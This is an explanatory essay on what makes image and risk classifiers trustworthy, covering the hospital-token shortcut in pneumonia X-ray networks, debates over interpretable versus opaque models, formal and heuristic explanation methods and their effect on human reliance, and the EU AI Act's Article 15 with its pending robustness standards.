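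Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. Researchers stopped the trial early because these participants developed more lung cancer than the control group.

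Defenders of opaque diagnostic tools argue from this history that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, while careful trials can establish that something works even if nobody knows why. So if trials show that an opaque tool is more accurate than an understandable one, they argue, choosing the understandable one harms patients through more missed diseases and unnecessary tests. Hatherley and colleagues quote the charge that such a preference is a "lethal prejudice".

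The defenders require developers to state the exact task, test the tool on data from several places, compare it with existing practice in trials and keep checking it after release. A neural network that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 shows why stating the task matters. It predicted deaths from pneumonia, and it ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The ranking was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have turned away asthmatic patients, who depended on that care.

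Critics of opaque models take this case as proof that people need to see inside them, and Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model whose handling of asthma they could correct. Defenders answer that the network correctly predicted who was likely to die under current care, and that nobody had tested whether it could predict who would die without that care. Both readings are reasonable, but someone has to notice that these are different questions. Here the difference became obvious because people could read one of the models and see its odd result about asthma.

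### Classifiers that recognise the hospital

A record of success has a limitation that applies to any opaque classifier:

1. The record shows that the classifier succeeded under past conditions.
2. Its success may depend on a cue that matches the correct label only under those conditions.
3. A classifier that uses such a cue and one that does not can have equally good records.
4. So the record alone does not show why the classifier succeeded or whether it will keep succeeding when conditions change.

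Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented such a cue in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Radiographers place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. A neural network trained to recognise the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH.

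The hospital where an image was taken strongly predicts the diagnosis. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. As a result, Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined data, but about 20% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that uses only the hospital's name achieves an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia network on images from both hospitals and tested it on new images.

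| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is higher than the score for either hospital alone. Within one hospital, all the images share a source, so recognising it does not help. In the combined set, the network could raise its score a great deal by ranking nearly all Mount Sinai images above nearly all NIH ones.

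These figures show that 0.931 was a misleading estimate. The network still scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained at a single hospital, which scored 0.756 and 0.725, but the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rank the three reliably.

A second experiment is better evidence that the cue harms performance. Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana, so a buyer who saw only the scores from the two hospitals would have chosen the classifier that did worse in Indiana.

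Testing local robustness would not expose the problem, because changing each pixel slightly does not remove a metal token. A network could rely on the token and still give the same label throughout a small neighbourhood of the image.

Other medical image sets have similar flaws. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* warns that many studies of COVID-19 took their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A network distinguishing these images from those of adults with COVID-19 could score well by recognising a child's chest.

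### The case for understanding

Rudin, a computer scientist, concludes from cases like these that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly. Adding an explanation to a black box, a model too complicated for anyone to follow or one that its owner keeps secret, is not enough. The argument has four premises:

1. If a separate explanation matched a black box on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
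2. Any explanation worth adding therefore differs from the black box somewhere, and a user often cannot tell where.
3. People cannot base trust in a model on explanations that may be wrong about it.
4. For most high-stakes tasks, developers can build an understandable model that is just as accurate.

Rudin's main evidence for the fourth premise is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The longer COMPAS form also makes mistakes more likely. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who does not know this may fail to allow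 for it.

The third premise is too strong, because a doctor can benefit from an approximate account of a model, just as a traveller can benefit from a simplified map. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes this reply, arguing that approximations can improve users' understanding of how a system functions and raise the accuracy of doctors who work with it. How well explanations do this is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how one defines and tests them.

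Rudin and the defenders of opaque medical tools disagree mainly about the fourth premise. The defenders' argument applies only when the opaque tool is more accurate, which Rudin thinks is rare. For records with meaningful entries, such as age and number of arrests, the evidence from COMPAS supports Rudin. For images, Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains and claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability even if it reduces accuracy, because clinicians' preference for it gives designers a reason to provide it, since an accurate tool can't help patients if nobody uses it.

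Rudin also believes that an interpretable model, or even an explanation of the black box, would have revealed the problem with the X-rays, but this is less certain. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network, pointed to the metal token in the network trained to recognise hospitals. But on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A heatmap that highlighted the lungs could therefore look reassuring even if the network was responding to traces of a particular scanner. The clearest evidence of harm came from testing in Indiana, the kind of test that defenders of opaque tools already require.

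Testing cannot cover conditions that have not occurred or that nobody has thought of. If the data for the two-reading classifier contain no second reading above 0.6, tests on those data cannot show how the classifier behaves above that value. But an engineer who can read the score formula, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4, and knows that the second sensor drifts upwards in warm weather can predict before summer that the classifier will assign class 0 to a first reading of 0.6 once the second reading reaches 0.8.

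So neither reliability nor understandability is always necessary for justified reliance. If conditions are stable and someone keeps checking the results, good evidence of reliability can be enough, as it was for aspirin. Understanding matters more when conditions are likely to change, when people want to use a classifier for a new purpose, or when it has failed and someone has to fix it, since an error rate measures how often a classifier fails but doesn't show what to repair.

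### Whether software can be trustworthy at all

Some philosophers, including Thomas Metzinger in 2019 and Mark Ryan in 2020, object to calling software trustworthy in the first place. Their objection draws on a distinction between trust and reliance that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. We rely on a stool to hold our weight, and if it breaks we may be hurt or annoyed. If a friend breaks a promise, we feel betrayed. The argument runs as follows:

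1. Trustworthiness means being worthy of trust, and trust, unlike reliance, involves expecting someone to honour a commitment.
2. Only an agent with intentions, whom others can hold responsible, can honour or betray a commitment.
3. A classifier has no intentions, and nobody can hold it responsible.
4. A classifier can therefore be reliable but not trustworthy.

The choice of words matters because people who direct their trust at a product may stop asking whether the company that sells it deserves trust. A related worry is "ethicswashing", a misleading show of commitment to ethical standards. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, suspect that some work on trustworthy AI may be ethicswashing, because it produces principles without practical methods.

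Jacovi and colleagues accept that software has no intentions, but reply that people treat it as if it did, so people's attitude towards it is closer to trust than to reliance. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can trust software, but not to the claim that software cannot deserve trust. A child's trust in a doll does not make the doll trustworthy. To answer the second claim, they use their own definition, under which trustworthiness is the capability to keep a contract. The objectors could accept everything this definition implies about classifiers and call the property reliability with respect to a stated task.

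Another reply rejects the premise that only responsible agents can have commitments to meet. Simion and Kelp (2023) argue that an AI system can have obligations that come from its function, much as a heart is supposed to pump blood, and that a trustworthy system is one that meets them. This explains how software without intentions can fall short of a standard, but it also makes the judgement depend on what the function is. The pneumonia network did well if its function was to rank images from two hospitals, but much worse than its score suggested if its function was to detect disease in a patient's lungs.

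Zanotti and colleagues (2023) defend the notion of trustworthy AI against proposals to replace it with reliability. One reason to keep the notion is that "reliable" leaves out things people care about when they depend on a system. A credit model can predict defaults reliably and still discriminate against some applicants. But critics of the notion can answer that discrimination is a reason to distrust the bank, which chose the model and can change it.

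The two sides use different vocabulary, but both involve people who can be held responsible. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer is obliged to keep it, and they classify trust in the developer as ordinary trust between people. In the aviation model, a manufacturer submits evidence, an authority approves it and investigators report on failures. The formula leaves these people out only if certification is reduced to a proof about a network and explanation to an account of one output.

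## What makes a classifier's decision understandable

Explanation is the second of the two parts of trustworthiness in the survey by Huang and colleagues. Testing whether a classifier's decisions are explainable requires a definition of an explanation and of what makes one good, and the survey provides both.

An explanation of a single decision (Definition 2) is another representation of the input x that uses no more numbers than x. For an image, it might be a short list of pixels. An explanation of a whole model (Definition 3) consists of two functions. The function g₂ shortens the input, and g₁ computes an output from the shortened input, so g₁(g₂(x)) is a simpler stand-in for the classifier. Huang and colleagues expect the stand-in to be somewhat less accurate.

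The two-reading classifier outputs class 1 when 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 is positive. One model explanation uses only the first reading and outputs class 1 when that reading is above 0.45. If each reading is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, this rule gives the same label as the classifier for 87.5% of inputs.

Definition 2 limits the length of an explanation but not its content. At (0.6, 0.5), the first reading alone, the second alone and the pair all qualify as explanations. To measure quality as well, the survey's Definition 16 assumes a function that scores each explanation of an input between 0 and 1 by how highly people rate it. Under Definition 17, an explanation is valid if its score is above 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance rather than a radius.

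Raters judge an explanation from the input and the explanation alone, so their rating doesn't depend on the classifier. Suppose one network detects pneumonia from the lungs in an X-ray and another from the metal token that identifies the hospital. A heatmap that highlights the lungs gets the same rating for both networks, even though it is wrong about the second. The hospital most needs to see the heatmap that correctly highlights the token, but raters might give it a low rating because it looks like a mistake.

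Huang and colleagues suggest that human ratings can serve as the ground truth, but concede that such ratings are hard to approximate. Ratings can show whether people are able to follow an explanation, which matters because an explanation nobody can follow is useless, but they can't show whether the explanation is true of the classifier.

### Faithfulness and predicting the label

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the classifier does. For a model explanation, this can be measured by how often the stand-in and the classifier agree, which is 87.5% for the one-reading rule. That average does not show where they disagree. At (0.6, 0.9), which a drifting second sensor could produce, the classifier outputs class 0 but the rule gives class 1, so an engineer who knew only the rule would not foresee this error.

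Simulatability is how well a person can predict the classifier's output. Researchers can measure it by showing people new inputs, with or without an explanation, and counting how often they predict the classifier's label, whether or not that label is right. Someone who applied the one-reading rule without mistakes would score 87.5%. The full formula would allow a perfect score, but only for people who make no arithmetic mistakes.

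With larger models, a description can be faithful without being simulatable, and vice versa. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict a label. A short rule may let people predict most labels correctly but leave out the cases in which the network fails.

### Ranking the features

Many explanations of single decisions rank the input's features by how much each contributed to the score. Shapley values, the basis of a popular tool called SHAP, come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The calculation has three steps:

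1. Choose a baseline, an input that stands for having no information, such as a black image or the average input.
2. Put the features in some order. Starting from the baseline, switch one feature at a time to its actual value and note how much the score changes.
3. Repeat this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average of the changes it caused.

The Shapley values add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. For the two-reading classifier, the score is 0.3 at the input (0.6, 0.5) and −0.4 at the baseline (0, 0). The Shapley values are 1.2 for the first reading and −0.5 for the second, which add up to 0.7.

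With (0.5, 0.5) as the baseline, the values are 0.2 and 0. Both baselines give correct results. Raising the second reading from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the label, but a user who saw only the results for this baseline might conclude that the second reading doesn't matter.

LIME, another popular method, fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs near the input. A straight-line fit to the readings here would give slopes of 2 and −1. The second reading therefore gets a score of −0.5, 0 or −1, depending on the method and the baseline. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that explanation methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision.

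Shapley values can also mislead when features matter only in combination. The small network that checks whether two sensors agree has a score of 0.25 minus the absolute difference between the readings. The score is 0.25 both at (0.5, 0.5) and at the baseline (0, 0). Changing either reading from 0 to 0.5 first lowers the score by 0.5, and changing the other then raises it by 0.5. Each reading's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, so both values are zero, although moving either reading by 0.25 on its own changes the label.

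One basic check on a ranking method is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and run the method again. If the ranking hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. A method that ranked readings by size would fail, for example, because it would put x₁ first at (0.6, 0.5) whatever the weights were. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a ranking can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

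Explanations from a method called Anchors are easier to test because they select parts of an image that should almost always be enough to produce the label. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) tested this by keeping the selected parts and replacing the rest with other images from the same data set. Out of 100 explanations for handwritten digits, 85 preserved the label through 10 replacements, but only 37 did so through 1,000. For traffic signs, the numbers were 72 and 15. One replacement led the classifier to label a "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

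An Anchors explanation is only supposed to preserve the label "almost always", so requiring it to do so in all of 1,000 replacements is harsh. An explanation that preserved the label in 99% of independent replacements would have a 90% chance of surviving 10 of them but practically no chance of surviving 1,000. So the test shows that Anchors gives no guarantee, but not that most of its explanations are badly wrong.

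### Explanations with a proof

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) formally defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the classifier's label, whatever values the other features take.

The algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. At each step, a solver checks whether the values of the remaining features still guarantee the label. If they do, the feature is dropped permanently, and otherwise it is kept. This takes one check per feature and ends with a set from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. Finding the smallest such set can take exponentially many checks.

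A decision can have more than one minimal explanation. In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a model takes two whole numbers and outputs class 1 unless both are zero or less. For the input (3, 2), either number alone guarantees class 1. Someone told only "because the first number is 3" could wrongly conclude that the second number alone would not have been enough.

Requiring the label to stay the same whatever values the other features take is usually too strict for images, because it covers inputs that no camera would record. Wu and colleagues therefore call a set of features a robust explanation if the label stays the same whenever those features keep their values and every other feature changes by at most ε. The explanation is optimal if allowing any one of its features to vary as well could change the label.

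Each check is then a local robustness query in which some features stay fixed, so an ordinary verifier can answer it. Any counterexample shows how the newly released feature can help change the decision.

For the two-reading classifier at (0.6, 0.5), four radii give four different results:

| L∞ radius | Lowest score, both vary | Lowest score, x₁ fixed | Lowest score, x₂ fixed | Minimal explanation |
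|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.12 | Empty |
| 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 | Either x₁ or x₂ |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | x₁ |
| 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 | Both |

At a radius of 0.2, the explanation means the label will be class 1 as long as the first reading is 0.6 and the second stays within 0.2 of 0.5. At a radius of 0.4, fixing the first reading no longer guarantees that label. The counterexample is (0.6, 0.9), the same sensor-drift error that the one-reading rule did not show.

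### Why a robust decision has an empty explanation

If a decision is locally robust at radius ε, no feature has to stay fixed to preserve the label, so the optimal explanation at that radius is the empty set. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a larger radius. In one of their examples, a network recognises a handwritten 0. The pixels that must stay fixed roughly trace the digit when pixels may change by up to 5% of the brightness range, but none has to stay fixed when the limit is 1%.

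Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) showed that explanations and adversarial examples are linked by a general mathematical relation called hitting set duality. Within a given radius of an input, a set of features is an explanation exactly when every input that the classifier labels differently also differs from the original input in at least one of those features. If the classifier labels no input within the radius differently, the empty set meets this condition.

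The survey's formula is therefore hard to read as a robustness certificate plus a formal explanation, because a decision cannot have both a certificate and a non-empty optimal explanation at the same radius. A classifier that always answers "cat", for example, has an empty explanation at every radius.

An empty explanation correctly shows that nothing needs to stay fixed for the label to survive changes this small. But a doctor who asks why a scan was labelled "malignant" wants to know what distinguishes it from a benign one, which requires comparing it with less similar scans.

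A developer can use a small radius for the certificate and a larger one for the explanation. At the larger radius, some changes may alter the true class, such as when a grey stroke turns a 1 into a 4. An explanation should include the pixels of that stroke. It will also include pixels that change the network's label but would not change a person's. The proof does not distinguish between the two kinds, so people have to look at the counterexamples.

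The algorithm from Wu and colleagues explains whatever label the network gives, so a proved explanation does not show that the label is correct. Such an explanation is useful to an investigator who wants to know what led to an error, but a patient should not take the proof as support for a diagnosis.

### The size and cost of proved explanations

In the 2022 experiments, proved explanations contained fewer pixels than those from Anchors and LIME but took much longer to compute. These are averages per image:

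| Method | Pixels, digits | Seconds, digits | Pixels, traffic signs | Seconds, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 180.6 | 174.8 | 357.0 | 853.9 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.5 | 557.7 | 26.2 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9.0 | 452.9 | 7.9 |

Comparing the sizes of the explanations favors VeriX, because its explanations only had to keep the label the same under changes of 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs. An Anchors explanation is meant to keep the label the same even when the rest of the image is completely different. Smaller changes are less likely to change the label, so fewer pixels have to stay fixed.

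The order in which the algorithm visits the pixels also affects the size of the explanation. When Wu and colleagues started with the pixels that affected the network's confidence least, the average explanation for a digit had 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. Some of the selected pixels were in the black background. To recognise a 2, the network needs some background pixels to be black, because white pixels there could make the digit a 0 or a 3. A person asked to mark the important parts would probably mark only the white strokes.

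*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) has since introduced a tool, FaVeX, that reduces the time considerably. FaVeX first tests large batches of features together, halving a batch whenever a check fails. Once it reaches a single feature that it can't prove irrelevant, it tests the rest one by one. It also reuses work from earlier checks. In particular, it starts each search for a counterexample from the closest near miss in the previous search and varies only the newly released feature.

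On networks with 100 ReLU neurons, FaVeX was up to 16 times as fast as the earlier batch method. For small photographs from CIFAR-10, the average time fell from 198 to 14 seconds, and for traffic signs from 477 to 30 seconds. The explanations stayed the same size, at about 204 features for the photographs and 287 for the signs.

Larger networks are harder to explain because many checks time out. When a check times out, the standard method keeps the feature in the explanation, although it may be irrelevant. On a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons and a limit of 60 seconds per check, the standard method took four hours per handwritten digit. Its explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, but it found no counterexamples, so it had not shown that any of those pixels were necessary.

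De Palma and colleagues therefore divide the pixels into three groups: those for which the verifier proves that the label cannot change, those for which it finds a counterexample, and those that remain undecided. They also let the undecided pixels vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

With this change, explaining a digit took 74 minutes. The average explanation had 457 pixels, of which 207 had counterexamples and 249 were undecided. Explaining a photograph took 109 minutes instead of about seven hours. These averages come from only three images per data set, so they are a rough guide to typical size.

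A counterexample also proves less than it does under the original definition, because it may change undecided pixels as well as the one being tested. The tested pixel might not affect the decision if the undecided ones stayed fixed. In a small example with nine inputs, the standard method proved one input irrelevant, but the new method found a counterexample for it.

Proof guarantees that the explanation is faithful to what the network does within the radius. But it does little for simulatability, because few people could look at 457 marked pixels and predict how the network would label the next digit.

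### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

A doctor who uses a classifier needs to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Experiments usually give people a series of cases with advice from an AI system, show only some of the people an explanation, and compare the two groups' decisions.

People's accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether they rely on an AI appropriately. Suppose the AI is right in 75% of cases and people who ignore it are right in 50%. If an explanation persuades them to follow the AI in an extra 10% of cases, chosen at random, their accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points even though they are no better at recognising its mistakes.

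Explanations add little to people's accuracy when they already have an AI's advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies of classification tasks. People given both AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, in comparisons covering 4,589 participants. They did better than people given AI advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), in comparisons covering 7,706 participants. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the gain from adding explanations would be about one point.

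The small gain may also be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag left out studies in which people predicted the model's output, so the result applies to decisions about the task, not to simulatability.

In a preregistered experiment with 240 people, Mishra and colleagues measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Participants judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Written explanations made their decisions more accurate, but also made them more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong. As in the example above, accuracy can rise this way even if people become no better at recognising mistakes.

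The experiment also tested another kind of transparency by showing some participants the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. The cases were chosen so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was correct, but seeing it still made participants more likely to follow the advice, while seeing disagreement did not change their decisions.

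Explanations can increase trust without helping people find errors. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that explainability was associated with higher trust, though results varied widely between studies. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people with access to explanations felt that they understood the system better and trusted it more, which partly explained why they relied on it too much. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding written explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Such explanations could score well under Definition 17 and still lead to worse decisions.

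How people use an explanation may depend on what else they can check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

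Feedback might help people learn when to believe an explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse when people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, and 0.3 better when they had both explanations and feedback.

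The positive figure is uncertain. It rests on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and its 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to only some participants, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback is also hard to provide in some settings where explanations matter most. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

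Explaining the model as a whole has produced a more encouraging result. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which experts made predictions in their own field and could hand any case over to an AI system. Experts who first received an explanation of the system's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, so they handed over cases more often and more effectively.

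## Trustworthiness as a list of properties in standards and law

Huang and colleagues reduce trustworthiness to certification and explanation. Standards bodies and regulators usually define it with a longer list, which can include privacy, fairness and human oversight. Most of these lists include safety, robustness and explainability, but they differ in how they relate the three to trustworthiness and to each other.

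### Four official definitions

ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international vocabulary, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Its examples of these expectations include safety, robustness, privacy and transparency, and which ones apply depends on the context. The expectations resemble the contract in Jacovi and colleagues' definition, but the ISO/IEC definition also requires that someone be able to check whether the system meets them. A diagnostic tool that worked well but could not be tested would therefore be trustworthy only under Jacovi and colleagues' definition.

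The ISO/IEC definition does not specify whose expectations take priority. A bank expects a credit classifier to predict defaults, and an applicant expects equal treatment. A classifier that predicts well but discriminates meets only the bank's expectation.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published its guidelines in 2019. As Papademas and colleagues summarise them, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and developers achieve this by meeting seven requirements:

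1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental wellbeing
7. accountability

The American standards agency NIST also lists seven properties, but different ones. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The framework is voluntary. NIST is revising it, partly because the White House told the agency, in a July 2025 plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 remains in place until the revision is ready.

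The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses four "building blocks", which describe work for an applicant to do rather than properties for a system to have. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, they are:

- trustworthiness analysis, which describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics
- AI assurance, which covers the data, the training and the evidence that the model works
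- human factors, which cover what the crew needs to understand and how people and the system work together
- safety risk mitigation, which deals with the risk that remains if nobody can fully explain or assure the model

| Document | Safety | Robustness | Explainability | Is safety a part or a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | One example of a characteristic | Another example | Not among the examples, though transparency is | A part, if stakeholders expect it |
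| EU expert group | Shares a requirement with robustness | In the same requirement, and one of the three overall aims | Under transparency | Both, since a system must meet all seven requirements |
| NIST | A characteristic of its own | Under "valid and reliable" | A characteristic, together with interpretability | A part |
| EASA | Assessed in the first block, with remaining risk handled in the last | Under AI assurance | Split between AI assurance and human factors | A condition for approval |

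If safety is only one part of trustworthiness, good privacy might make up for poor safety in an overall judgement, but nothing can if safety is a necessary condition. NIST explicitly describes only validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness.

That condition excludes the classifier that always answers "cat". If it only sorts holiday photographs, it could arguably have the other six NIST characteristics, since it is harmless and easy to explain, and it treats everyone alike. It would then score six out of seven on a checklist with one point per characteristic.

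### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these words into duties for companies that sell high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the main text on classifier performance, which has five paragraphs:

1. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.
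2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring these levels.
3. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used.
4. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans can help to achieve this.
5. Systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples.

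*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reads paragraph 4, on robustness, as covering unintended causes and paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, as covering attacks. If dirt on a lens makes a classifier miss a tumour, paragraph 4 therefore applies, but if an attacker alters the same pixels by the same amounts, paragraph 5 applies. A robustness certificate is evidence for both requirements because it covers every change within its radius, whatever its cause.

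Paragraph 4 is also broader than local robustness. A system whose classifier often changes its label could comply if the system detects the problem and hands over to a person in time. The classifier would still be unsafe by Huang and colleagues' definition.

Whether these duties apply depends on what the system is for. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as assessing job applicants or creditworthiness, and others because they are safety components in regulated products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A classifier that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, but one that chooses the floor where an empty lift waits does not, because it only makes the service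 more efficient.

The Act covers cars and aircraft only indirectly. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, so an applicant still deals with EASA.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its preamble lists the late arrival of technical standards as one of the main reasons for the delay.

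A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the duties begin can also keep selling identical units without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design.

### The standards that are supposed to fill the gap

Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds. Standards are supposed to supply the detail, and companies have a strong reason to follow them. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a product made to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

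The standard meant to cover robustness was part of prEN 18229, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a series of draft European standards ("prEN" marks a draft). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have rearranged the series several times. Part 1 used to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, logging, transparency and human oversight were three separate parts, and accuracy and robustness were no longer in the series, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

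They returned on 4 August 2026 as two new projects, according to DIN's listings for the German edition of the *AI trustworthiness framework*. The entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its description covers only transparency.

| Part | Present subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft submitted for public comment in May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | DIN dates its edition of the draft January 2027 |
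| 3 | Human oversight | Draft open for comment until 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project opened in August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | Project opened in August 2026 |

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if the public comments were favourable. Finding experts was also difficult. StandICT.eu's appeal *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* describes the need for experts on these two subjects as urgent.

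Part 5 could easily miss the new deadline too. The schedule for Part 1 allows about a year between the start of public comment and publication. At that pace, a draft on robustness would have to be open for comment by early December 2026 to be published by the time the first high-risk duties apply. DIN lists no draft yet. Without a standard, companies would still have to comply, but they would have to work out for themselves what compliance requires.

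The draft European standard in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 1, defines harm as injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. As in IEC 61508, damage to property counts only if it can lead to harm to people. Under the draft, a credit classifier that unlawfully discriminates causes harm even though it injures nobody. According to a note in the draft, product safety standards understand safety as the absence of unacceptable risk, but in this document it means protection from harm caused by using the AI system.

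### Robustness, from legal phrase to test

Until Part 5 exists, the most detailed guidance on testing robustness is the international ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers only neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of methods, Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods such as verification, and Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) note that Part 1 was the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted, and consider it too general to guide a company.

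The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC (2025), defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No classifier can do this. An image classifier, for example, cannot maintain its performance when its camera is completely covered. The draft therefore has developers define a domain, the range of inputs they intend the network to handle, and then examine unusual conditions inside it and, if relevant, outside it.

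It also defines stability as the ability "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". This is almost exactly what Huang and colleagues called safety. In the standards, stability is one of several properties that make up robustness, which is one aspect of reliability. The draft also treats resistance to adversarial examples as part of robustness, whereas the AI Act deals with them under cybersecurity. The planned European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, follows the Act in covering adversarial examples, according to StandICT.eu.

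To get from "an appropriate level" of robustness to a test that a network can pass or fail, someone has to choose at least six numbers:

1. **The limits of the domain.** For example, how dark can a street be before the detector no longer has to work?
2. **The size of the perturbations.** This may be a radius, the strength of random noise or the density of fog.
3. **The operating point.** A detector that reports a pedestrian at a score of 0.3 misses fewer people than one that waits for 0.7, but gives more false alarms.
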